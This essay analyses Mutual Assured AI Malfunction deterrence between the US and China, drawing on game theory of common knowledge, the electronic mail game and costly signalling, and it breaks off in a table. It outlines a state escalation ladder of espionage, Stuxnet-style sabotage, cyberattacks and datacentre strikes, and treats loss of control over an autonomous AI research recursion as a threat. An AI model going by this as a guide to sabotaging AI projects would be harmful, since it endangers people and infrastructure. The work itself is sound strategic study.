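# Common knowledge and signalling failures in US–China AI competition

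## Deterrence by sabotage in the US–China AI competition

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each fears what the other might do with a long lead, especially in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence. Whoever does so first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

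*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way for states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, in which a government that makes the attempt can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring a ruinous reply. Such a threat works by shaping what the threatened government expects, so MAIM depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other and on how well each can signal what it would do.

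### Where the competition stands in December 2026

American laboratories lead Chinese ones by somewhat more than half a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, estimates the gap at six to nine months.

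Rankings of individual models change faster than these averages. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third worldwide in July and ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap that small can still mean a lag of months, since gaining a few points on a benchmark can take half a year. CAISI compared only publicly released models, and it is harder to judge what laboratories in either country are holding back.

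The gap in computing power is much wider. The Hoover essay puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times. Export controls account for much of the difference. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), and in November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in third countries. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030 the advantage would be between five and seventeen times, depending mostly on how fast China learns to make its own chips. Under a more permissive policy, it would shrink to five or three times.

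Whether a lead of some months threatens anyone's survival depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Laboratories already do this in part. Rhodium Group judges that the full version, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. It sees the fundamental question in the American debate over chip controls as whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or play out gradually. The case for MAIM also depends on the answer.

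### The parts of a deterrent threat

Deterrence means trying to stop a rival from doing something by making it expect to be worse off if it does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, defines it as "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior".

A deterrent threat requires four things. The government making it needs the capability to carry it out and the resolve to do so, meaning that it is willing to act and accept the consequences. It also needs a red line, the act that will trigger the response. Finally, it must promise, openly or tacitly, not to attack a rival that stays behind the line, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by stopping.

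A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Let V be what a government expects to gain if its AI project succeeds, and C what sabotage would cost it over and above the loss of the project. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that sabotage stops the project if it crosses the red line, and q the chance that the rival attacks it anyway if it holds back. Crossing the line is then worth (1 − p)V − pC, and holding back is worth −qC. The government holds back when

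(p − q) × C > (1 − p) × V.

If the prize and the penalty are equally large and the government fully trusts the promise (q is zero), it holds back once p, its estimate of the chance of sabotage if it presses ahead, exceeds 50 percent. If it sees a 40 percent chance of attack even when it complies, p must exceed 70 percent. A prize ten times the penalty is a modest assumption for something that might decide who runs the world, yet p must then exceed about 91 percent even with full trust in the promise.

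All four quantities are the target's own estimates, so a sabotage unit the target has never heard of does not change p, however capable the unit is.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

The argument for deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with an "intelligence recursion," meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. In the paper's example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and 10,000 copies of it work around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that ran such a process might reach superintelligence while its rivals were still only months behind at the earlier pace of progress.

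They argue that a rival would find either outcome of such a project intolerable. If the state keeps control of its AI, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly. It could develop new weapons faster than other countries could counter them, and some of these might undo nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are hidden. If the state loses control, every country is in danger, including those that took no part in the race. The three think loss of control is "highly likely" in an all-out recursion with present safeguards. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project even if it can't tell which outcome is coming.

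The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the project stays under control and yields something useful but short of a superweapon. Their own diagram of how an American crash programme might end includes this case, and shows Beijing treating the attempt as a severe escalation even though the balance of power has hardly moved. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one, and that no state can rely for its security on this not happening. Their answer has force, since governments do act on dangers they think merely possible, but it makes a government's resolve depend on a contested forecast about technology. A government that expects gradual gains from automated research will see less reason to run the risks of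 sabotage, and its rival may know this.

In their proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures. It starts with espionage to learn what the rival is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage of a project's results, which they compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Overt cyberattacks to disrupt the project follow, and then physical attacks on datacentres, which they think are probably unnecessary. The most severe step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

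Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas under nuclear mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's approach "preemption". In international relations, however, a pre-emptive attack usually means one that answers a strike believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack stops a rival from becoming stronger later. Most sabotage of an unfinished AI project would be preventive in that sense, and the 2025 paper itself uses the term "preventive sabotage". In an uncomfortable precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

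A team led by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, objected that the penalty is too small to deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the inequality above, this means that C is close to zero, so no threat short of certain sabotage is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the penalty would extend beyond losing the project. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, would face measures further up the ladder, and might switch to less dangerous research methods if the threats were attached to the most dangerous ones. Each of these does add to the penalty for racing, but the largest additions come from the measures higher up the ladder, and a saboteur would also suffer most from using them.

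### A default, or something still to build

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM as a plan, but they also write that it is already the default, because spying on and sabotaging a large AI project is easy compared with protecting one. They estimate that burying a datacentre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A would-be monopolist must therefore assume that competitors will disable its project before completion. They think no long treaty negotiation is needed: "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation."

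*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Besides supporting deterrence, this is meant to prevent misreading. If both sides understand the escalation ladder in advance, a government that discovers a cyberattack on its AI project can recognise it as a limited act of enforcement rather than the start of a war.

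Both governments are vulnerable by default, but deterrence also requires each to know that it is vulnerable and to expect the other to exploit this. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding the point when they describe the present condition as a "default regime of unstructured preemption" which MAIM's measures would make more stable. MAIM remains a proposal, and they cite no government that has adopted it as doctrine. They claim only that many analysts in the American national security establishment know the observations behind it, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. That would make each side aware separately, but MAIM's own condition for deterrence requires more than separate awareness.

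### Four facts that each side must grasp

"Readiness to maim" sounds like a single fact. For the threat to guide anyone's behaviour, each government has to grasp four.

Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to know where the red line lies. Hendrycks and Khoja draw it at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation with full autonomy. They grant that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague. But research is automated by degrees, and two governments could agree on the phrase "fully autonomous" while having different levels of automation in mind.

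The would-be saboteur must know whether anyone has crossed the line so that it can act at the right time and against the right target, rather than against, say, a datacentre that only runs a consumer chatbot. The racing government must believe that its rival can find out. If it thinks its project can't be detected, its estimate of p falls towards zero and the threat no longer restrains it. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage at first and on inspections later.

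A threat of sabotage deters only if it is real and the rival knows it is. Since the United States is ahead, the likelier target for now is an American project and the likelier saboteur is China, so deterrence depends mostly on how Americans judge Chinese capability and resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue fairly convincingly that the capability exists, since frontier datacentres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Resolve is harder to establish. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. Until it does, a government could reasonably doubt that its rival would risk a war over a training run.

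Finally, each side must know that restraint will be rewarded. This is the q of the inequality, and with two competitors it covers the rival's promises not to sabotage a project that stays within bounds and not to use the pause to race ahead. In the proposal, the reward for openness is a lower risk of attack and, in time, a share in AI's benefits without a fight over them. The American debate shows how hard that may be to offer. According to Rhodium Group's analysts, one camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, holds that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows in parallel, and therefore favours the tightest chip controls. Supporters think this policy makes American restraint possible, but Beijing could easily see it as a penalty that stays in place however China behaves.

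## Common knowledge and why nearly having it may not be enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, defines common knowledge much more strictly than everyday speech does, where it means whatever most people know. If readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge in the strict sense, the two governments will find that very hard to achieve, and in some situations no exchange of messages can achieve it.

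### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose American and Chinese officials each conclude, in separate classified studies, that a fully automated AI research programme would provoke sabotage. The conclusion is then mutual knowledge. But the Americans may not know that the Chinese have reached it, and if a spy tells them, the Chinese may not know that the Americans know. In each case, one side lacks a higher-order belief, which is a belief about what the other side believes.

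The philosopher David Lewis introduced the concept of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann put it into mathematical form in 1976. Aumann starts with a list of all possible situations. Each person's information sorts the list into groups of situations that the person can't tell apart. A person knows a fact if it holds in every situation in the group that contains the true one. The fact is common knowledge between two people if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the true one by a chain of steps, where each step links two situations that at least one of them can't tell apart. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives an equivalent definition, in which a fact is common knowledge if something has happened that guarantees the fact and that both people always recognise when it happens.

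A public announcement is the usual example of such an event, and it can matter even when everyone already knows what is announced. In a well-known puzzle, islanders must leave at dawn if they discover that their own eyes are blue. They have no mirrors and never discuss eye colour. Two of them, Ana and Ben, have blue eyes, and the rest have green. Everyone can see at least one blue-eyed person, so everyone knows that the island has some. But Ana thinks her own eyes may be green, so she can't rule out that Ben sees no blue eyes. Now a visitor whom everybody trusts tells the assembled islanders that at least one of them has blue eyes. Nobody leaves at the first dawn. Ana reasons that if her eyes were green, Ben would have realised that the visitor meant him and would have left. Ben reasons the same way about her, and both leave at the second dawn.

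The visitor told the islanders only what they already knew. If he had whispered it to each of them separately, it would have had no effect, because Ana would still not have known that Ben had heard it. Similarly, two governments that hear a warning read out in the same room each know that the other has heard it, which they would not know if each had been warned privately.

### The two generals

Governments often can't meet in one room and have to rely on messages. A classic puzzle about two generals shows how hard it is to create common knowledge that way. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a version in which two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. The northern general learns from a reliable report that the enemy is unprepared. The divisions will win if both attack an unprepared enemy at dawn, but a division that attacks alone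 or attacks a prepared enemy will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

The northern general sends a message to attack, but hesitates to march without knowing that it arrived. The southern general sends a confirmation, but doesn't know whether that arrived. The northern general can acknowledge the confirmation, but then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. However many messages are delivered, whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it got through.

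No other plan avoids this problem. Suppose that a plan with a fixed number of messages guaranteed that the generals always acted together, and consider its last message. The sender can't tell whether it arrives and so does the same thing either way. The receiver must also do the same thing either way, or one of them would sometimes march alone. The message therefore makes no difference, and the generals can drop it. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages remain. Then the southern general would have to attack without any idea whether the enemy was ready. The computer scientists E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published this proof, using gangsters instead of generals, in 1975.

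The proof rules out any plan that carries even a tiny risk of a lone attack, but real commanders accept small risks. Morris and Shin point out that if the generals could be relied on to follow orders, a simple plan would do very well. The north would attack whenever the enemy was unprepared, and the south would attack if it got the message. If one messenger in a hundred went astray, the plan would fail one time in a hundred. The difficulty returns when each general decides for himself at the moment of action, as governments do.

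### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) analysed players who decide for themselves and care only about the odds. Here is his game, recast as a choice between restraint and racing.

Washington and Beijing must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. A country that races gets 0. If both hold back, each gains M. A country that holds back while the other races loses L, and L is larger than M. With small probability d, a joint pause is unworkable, perhaps because nobody could monitor it, and a country that holds back then loses L whatever the other does. Only Washington finds out whether a pause is workable. If it is, Washington's computer sends Beijing a message. Beijing's computer automatically confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message is lost, which happens to each with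 probability e.

The game's payoffs favor restraint, since a country gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back. Communication is also reliable. If e is 0.01, the computers deliver an average of 99 messages before one is lost.

Now suppose M = 1, L = 2, e = 0.01 and d = 0.05. In the first case, a pause is unworkable. Washington knows this and races.

Next, suppose that Beijing has received nothing. Either a pause is unworkable and Washington sent no message, or Washington sent one and it went astray. The chance that a pause is unworkable is

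d / (d + (1 − d)e) = 0.05 / 0.0595,

or about 84 percent. Even if Beijing could count on Washington to hold back in the remaining 16 percent of cases, restraint would lose it about 1.5 on average. It races.

Then suppose that Washington has sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message disappeared, with probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation disappeared, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that the message itself was the one to go astray is

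e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e),

which comes to 0.5025. In that event Beijing has received nothing and, by the previous step, races. Washington can be at most 49.75 percent sure that Beijing will hold back. Restraint would bring it at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so Washington races as well, although it knows that a pause would work.

Beijing's position is the same if it has received and confirmed the first message but heard nothing more. The chance that its confirmation was lost is again 0.5025. If it was lost, Washington is in the position just described and races, so Beijing races too. That gives Washington a reason to race if it has received only one confirmation, and the argument repeats for every further message. Both countries race however many messages arrive, even after fifty deliveries, when each knows that a pause would work, knows that the other knows, and so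 on through dozens of layers.

A more reliable line wouldn't allow both governments to hold back unless it were perfect. Even if only one message in a million were lost, the sender of an unanswered message would think it slightly more likely than not that the message had never arrived, because a reply can be lost only if the original got through. The size of L matters more. Because L exceeds M, a government needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, and the government that sent the last message never is. If L were well below M, a little under 50 percent could be enough.

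### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, worked out what kind of near-certainty would be enough. A fact is common p-belief if each party is at least p sure of it, each is at least p sure that both are, and so on at every further layer. (Here p is a level of confidence, not the chance of sabotage it stood for earlier.) Common knowledge corresponds to p = 1.

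How large p must be depends on the stakes. If a government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at r, restraint is worth rM − (1 − r)L, and racing is worth 0. Holding back pays if

r > L / (L + M).

With L = 2 and M = 1, the threshold is two thirds. If it is common two-thirds belief that a pause is workable, there is an equilibrium in which both countries hold back, meaning neither gains by departing from the plan if the other keeps to it.

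A single message can produce the mutual restraint that endless confirmations never do. Suppose that Washington sends one message if a pause is workable, and Beijing sends no reply. Washington then holds back, 99 percent sure that the message arrived. Beijing holds back if it receives the message and races if it doesn't. Neither wants to depart from this plan, and when a pause is workable, both hold back 99 percent of the time. With these stakes, the plan would work even if nearly a third of all messages were lost.

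Less communication can achieve more because a missing confirmation is a reason for doubt only when one was expected. If Washington expects no reply, it stays 99 percent sure that its message arrived. If it expects a reply and gets none, its confidence falls to just under half, and Beijing has to allow for that. Morris and Shin conclude that generals would be foolish to try to coordinate by endless confirmations.

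A mediator can achieve the same thing. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a mediator who tells both players which game they are in, so neither relies on the other to find out. They can then coordinate even though the facts are at most mutual knowledge, provided that messages fail rarely enough, because a player who has heard from the mediator has good reason to think that the other has too. The paper concludes that how people communicate deserves more attention than how many layers of knowledge they build up.

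Morris shows that, 99 percent of the time, one party can be 99 percent sure of a fact, 99 percent sure that the other is 99 percent sure of it, and so on forever, even though the fact is never common belief even at the 51 percent level. This can happen because someone who is 99 percent sure of each of several things may be much less sure that they are all true, and common p-belief requires confidence in the combination at every layer. An intelligence agency could therefore report high confidence on every question about a rival's beliefs without giving its government enough to act on.

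Even common p-belief is enough for coordination only when the choices are fairly simple. In an example from Morris and Shin, the two generals are now at peace and meet each weekend on a long main street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end when it is dry and the restaurant at the other end when it is wet, but they care most about being at the same spot. One general sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1 percent of the time. On a dry day, the general who sees the weather hedges against a wrong forecast by stopping 1 percent of the way along from the bar. The other allows for both the forecast error and the hedge, and stops about 2 percent of the way along. Each adjustment leads to another, and each one shrinks the distance between the dry-day spot and the wet-day spot by 2 percent, so the only stable arrangement is to go to the same place whatever the weather.

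If the two governments are choosing only between racing and stopping, they can coordinate despite a little doubt. An understanding in which both continuously adjust their restraint to how dangerous the latest systems look is more like the main street example. If the comparison holds, a crude fixed limit would last longer than a finely graded one, even if both sides would prefer the graded one.

Uncertainty about timing causes a similar problem. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, but the generals have no synchronised clocks and don't know whether delivery was instant or took a moment. Each prefers to wait until the other is certainly attacking, so neither ever starts. Governments share a calendar, so a pause that begins on a stated date avoids this problem, but one that begins "once the other side has begun" does not.

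### When each side sees the situation slightly differently

Governments can't always choose how they learn things, and they may reach slightly different assessments of the same situation. Morris and Shin report that such small differences are enough to bring back the unravelling. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had shown in 1993 that two players who each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the stakes can end up in the same position as players who communicate through an unreliable mail system.

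Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008; journal version 2010) used this idea in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* to study whether weapons keep the peace. In their model, two armed groups repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to stay peaceful or attack. P is the value of lasting peace, F is the payoff from striking a peaceful rival, W is the payoff when both strike at once, and S is the payoff from being struck first. In a war, striking first is best and being struck first is worst, so F > W > S.

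If the value of peace is common knowledge, peace can last as long as P is greater than F. Only greed matters, because neither group fears a surprise attack. More weapons make any war more destructive and lower F, so they always help keep the peace.

The condition is stricter if each group makes its own very accurate but private estimate of what peace is worth. Peace then lasts only if

P > F + (W − S).

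The extra term, W − S, is what a group saves by attacking at the same time as its rival instead of being taken by surprise. It measures the fear of a surprise attack, and it stays in the condition no matter how small the errors in the estimates become. More weapons still lower F, but they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack so badly that W − S rises by more than F falls. Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

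| | Fewer weapons | More weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lasting peace (P) | 10 | 10 |
| Striking a peaceful rival (F) | 8 | 7 |
| Both striking at once (W) | 4 | 3 |
| Being struck first (S) | 3 | −2 |
| P must exceed, with common knowledge | 8 | 7 |
| P must exceed, with slightly different views | 9 | 12 |

The additional weapons make peace more secure when there is common knowledge, but destroy it when the two sides' views differ slightly. This happens even though peace is worth as much as before and every kind of war has become worse.

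Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the effect depends on the weapon. Nuclear arsenals can devastate both sides no matter who strikes first, so W − S is small and the weapons deter war. Weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic guns, can make a surprise attack decisive and war therefore more likely.

They did not study AI, and it isn't obvious where the tools of sabotage belong. An attack that wrecked a rival's datacentres and left the attacker's own running would give a large advantage to whoever moved first, as the guns do. But a country whose datacentres have been hit may still have its hackers and missiles. If it could quickly do the same damage back, being struck first would be little worse than a simultaneous exchange, and the tools would be less dangerous to peace. So a government that wants to use sabotage as a deterrent should consider whether each side could still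 retaliate after being hit, as well as how much damage each could do.

Unequal strength has a similarly mixed effect in the model. With common knowledge, it always makes peace harder because it tempts the stronger side to attack. When the two sides see the situation slightly differently, it can help keep the peace, since the stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has less to gain by launching one. The weaker side must still be able to seriously harm an attacker. On this reasoning, America's large advantage in computing power need not be destabilising in itself, as long as China can still do serious harm to an American project.

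### People who coordinate anyway

But people coordinate all the time without common knowledge, as Morris and Shin acknowledge. Languages work, and so do computer networks with unreliable connections. Rubinstein calls his own example paradoxical. After a hundred delivered messages, a government would have to follow a hundred-step argument to conclude that it should race, and economists widely accept that real people don't reason that far. Someone who stops after five steps, and expects the other side to do the same, finds a reason to race only if very few messages have got through. So a long, friendly exchange over a hotline would probably reassure both governments.

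The objection counts against the endless induction, but experimental evidence suggests that people do care whether knowledge is common. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues asked participants to decide whether to attempt a risky form of cooperation with a partner. Some learned the payoffs from a loudspeaker broadcast, some from a messenger who informed both partners, and some separately from their partners. More people took the risk after the broadcast than in either other condition. The researchers conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that gives them grounds to coordinate.

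Fewer people tried to cooperate without common knowledge, but cooperation did not collapse entirely as it does in Rubinstein's game. The participants were also individuals, and governments might follow the theory more or less closely than they did. Officials have advisers paid to think several steps ahead, which might bring them closer to the theory, but they also have long experience of dealing with one another, which the participants lacked. The safest reading is that shared, public information makes risky cooperation more likely but is not strictly necessary for it.

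### How much of this MAIM needs

A one-way threat needs much less than common knowledge. The only beliefs in the previous section's deterrence inequality are the threatened government's own estimates of the danger. If Beijing convinces Washington that it would disable a runaway American project, Washington has a reason to hold back even if Beijing doesn't realise that Washington is convinced. The condition that Hendrycks and colleagues set is therefore stronger than necessary for this part of MAIM, their deterrence scheme.

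However, the target's belief in the threat is enough only if the saboteur responds to what the target does, and not to guesses about what it is thinking. If Beijing doesn't know that Washington took its warning seriously, it may mistake an ambiguous new datacentre for defiance and attack a project that was staying within bounds. An American government that suspects this has less to gain from restraint.

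Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government must think that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. That will depend mostly on whether it thinks its rivals see AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as the source of a decisive strategic advantage. So even the simplest threat depends on one higher-order belief. If American officials are sure that China could sabotage a project but think that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, they will not expect an attack.

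Stable mutual restraint needs more layers of knowledge about what the other side knows, because each government holds back only if it expects the other to do so and knows that the other is making the same calculation. Common p-belief would be enough, but the required probability p can be high. If being left behind is ten times as bad as a joint pause is good, each side must be about 91 percent sure that the other will hold back.

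A threat of sabotage can lower that threshold, which counts in MAIM's favour. In Rubinstein's game a country that races alone loses nothing. If it instead expects to lose C, holding back is the better choice when r > L / (L + M + C). With L = 2, M = 1 and C = 2, the required confidence falls from 67 percent to 40 percent. Morris and Shin show that much of the fragility disappears once the figure is below half. By their formula, if a pause is 95 percent likely to be workable, there is an equilibrium in which both sides hold back at least 85 percent of the time, whatever system of messages they use. But the threshold falls below half only if C is larger than L − M, and Rehman's team at RAND objects that a racer hit by sabotage loses little beyond the project it would have given up anyway.

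It also assumes that racing alone brings no reward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that the gains from racing are smaller than its advocates think, score joint restraint and racing alone at 3 points each, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. They ask readers to attend to the order of these scores, not their exact size. In that order, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't, so the slightest doubt about the rival favours racing. If a threat of sabotage took one point off the value of racing alone, restraint would be the better choice for a government that was more than 50 percent sure its rival would hold back. They also consider deterrence and cooperation as ways to make a rival less likely to race, but are unsure whether deterrence would be worth the risk of escalation.

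So far, "Washington" and "Beijing" have each stood for a single decision-maker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that, as in nuclear security, there is always someone who doesn't get the word. The understanding has to reach the people who approve a training run, the officers who plan a cyberattack and the analysts who interpret one. If forty people had to understand the arrangement, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all forty did would be about 67 percent, just above the two-thirds that restraint required in the example. These chances are not really independent, because people in the same organisation talk to one another, but talking can spread a mistake as easily as correct it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, keeps changing. An understanding that both governments share about today's large datacentres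 may not cover a method that needs far less computing power.

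## Threats, bluffs and costly signals

A government racing to build superintelligence has to judge whether a rival's threat of sabotage is real. The rival can say it is, but a rival that would never attack has just as much reason to say so. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristic, in this case its willingness to attack, its type. The rival is either resolved or unresolved, and the racing government has to guess which.

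### Why rivals misrepresent themselves

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments ever fight. War is wasteful, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. But each state knows things about itself that the other doesn't, such as how well its forces would perform and how much it would endure before giving in. Pooling this information would usually reveal a settlement, but states don't pool it because each also wants the larger share.

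A state that wants more has reason to exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight. It may also have reason to hide them, if openness would help the rival prepare, spoil a surprise attack or make the state look like the aggressor. Fearon finds both motives at work in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept military measures against Serbia. Russia did go to war, but German leaders had expected such warnings whether or not it would fight, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor concealed how firmly his government backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already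 much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

The same temptations exist in the competition over AI. A laboratory that has begun to automate its research has reason to hide this from a potential saboteur. A government that wants to deter such research has reason to exaggerate how much of a rival's computing power it could disable, and to keep its real methods secret.

Statements that require no sacrifice and bind no one are called cheap talk. Fearon added cheap talk to a model in which one state decides how much to take from another without knowing whether the other will fight. The second state could first announce which interests it would defend by force. In nearly every equilibrium, the announcement changed neither how much the first state took nor the risk of war. If a tough announcement led the first state to take less, every state would make one, including those that would never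 fight, so the first state would learn nothing from it.

If Washington would slow down merely because Beijing declared that it would disable any fully automated AI research programme, Beijing should make the declaration whether or not it intends to follow through, and Washington knows this.

### How many bluffs a threat can survive

A little bluffing does no harm to sincere threats, but there is a limit. Suppose that one government in five is resolved. A racing state gains 3 if its rival leaves it alone, loses 5 if the rival sabotages it, and gets 0 if it stops. If x is the chance that the threat is real, racing is worth

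3(1 − x) − 5x = 3 − 8x.

The racing state therefore stops only if it thinks the threat is more than 37.5 percent likely to be real. Resolved governments always threaten, and a share b of the unresolved ones bluff. When the racing state hears a threat, the chance that it is real is

x = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8b).

| Unresolved governments that bluff | Chance that a threat is real | What the racing state does |
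|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Stops |
| A quarter | 50% | Stops |
| Half | 33% | Races |
| All | 20% | Races |

If bluffs exceed a limit of just under 42 percent of threats, even a resolved government's threat fails, and that government must then either attack or give up. The racing state makes no error of reasoning when it dismisses the sincere threat, because too many other threats are bluffs.

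The favourable rows of the table can last only if governments are penalised for being caught bluffing. Otherwise, whenever threats work, governments that lack resolve and have kept quiet can gain by bluffing too, and more of them will do so until threats stop working. Suppose a bluffer gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is exposed. Bluffing then settles at the 42 percent limit, where the racing state is indifferent between stopping and continuing, and the racing state stops one time in five. It stops half the time if an exposed bluffer loses 4, and never if an exposed bluffer loses nothing.

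Scholars disagree about how much an exposed bluff damages a country's credibility. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth, argues that credibility in a crisis depends on a country's power and interests, and that others will believe a threat it can carry out and has an interest in carrying out "even if the country has bluffed in the past". If Press is right, an exposed bluff does little to weaken the next threat, so a government has less to fear from being caught. But its rivals can also judge its threats by its power and interests, which are better evidence than its words.

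Some private warnings may be informative even when giving them has no obvious downside. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* points out that making a threat can be dangerous because it changes how the other side sees the state that makes it. A Chinese warning might lead Washington to disperse its datacentres, tighten chip controls or prepare reprisals. A government that cared little about superintelligence would not want to provoke these responses, so a warning would be some evidence that Beijing cared. The same danger can also keep a resolved government quiet. In some equilibria of Trager's model, war occurs because resolved states choose not to communicate their resolve. A state planning sabotage might do the same if a warning would give its target time to prepare.

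### Four kinds of costly signal

A threat is more convincing if it comes with a costly signal, an act that a bluffing government would lose too much by imitating. Suppose stopping the rival's project is worth 4 to an irresolute government and 10 to a resolute one. A visible sacrifice of 5 would then tell them apart, because only the resolute government would gain by making it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal costly. The first is tying hands, which means creating a cost that the leader will bear only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is a public vow that voters or colleagues would punish the leader for breaking. The second is sinking costs, which means spending money up front that the leader can't recover whatever happens next.

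Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender pays and in whether payment depends on what it does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses these differences to identify two more mechanisms. Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and decades of upkeep are instalments. The sender pays reducible costs now but can offset them later by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters are expensive, for instance, but they make a war less painful, so they are worth more to a government that means to fight.

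CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper's examples mostly concern promises to develop AI responsibly, but each has a counterpart in a threat of sabotage.

| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's AI example | A counterpart for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A leader's public vow to disable any project that crosses a red line |
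| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Giving up a valuable trade deal in protest at a rival's project |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | A permanent force assigned to a rival's datacentres |
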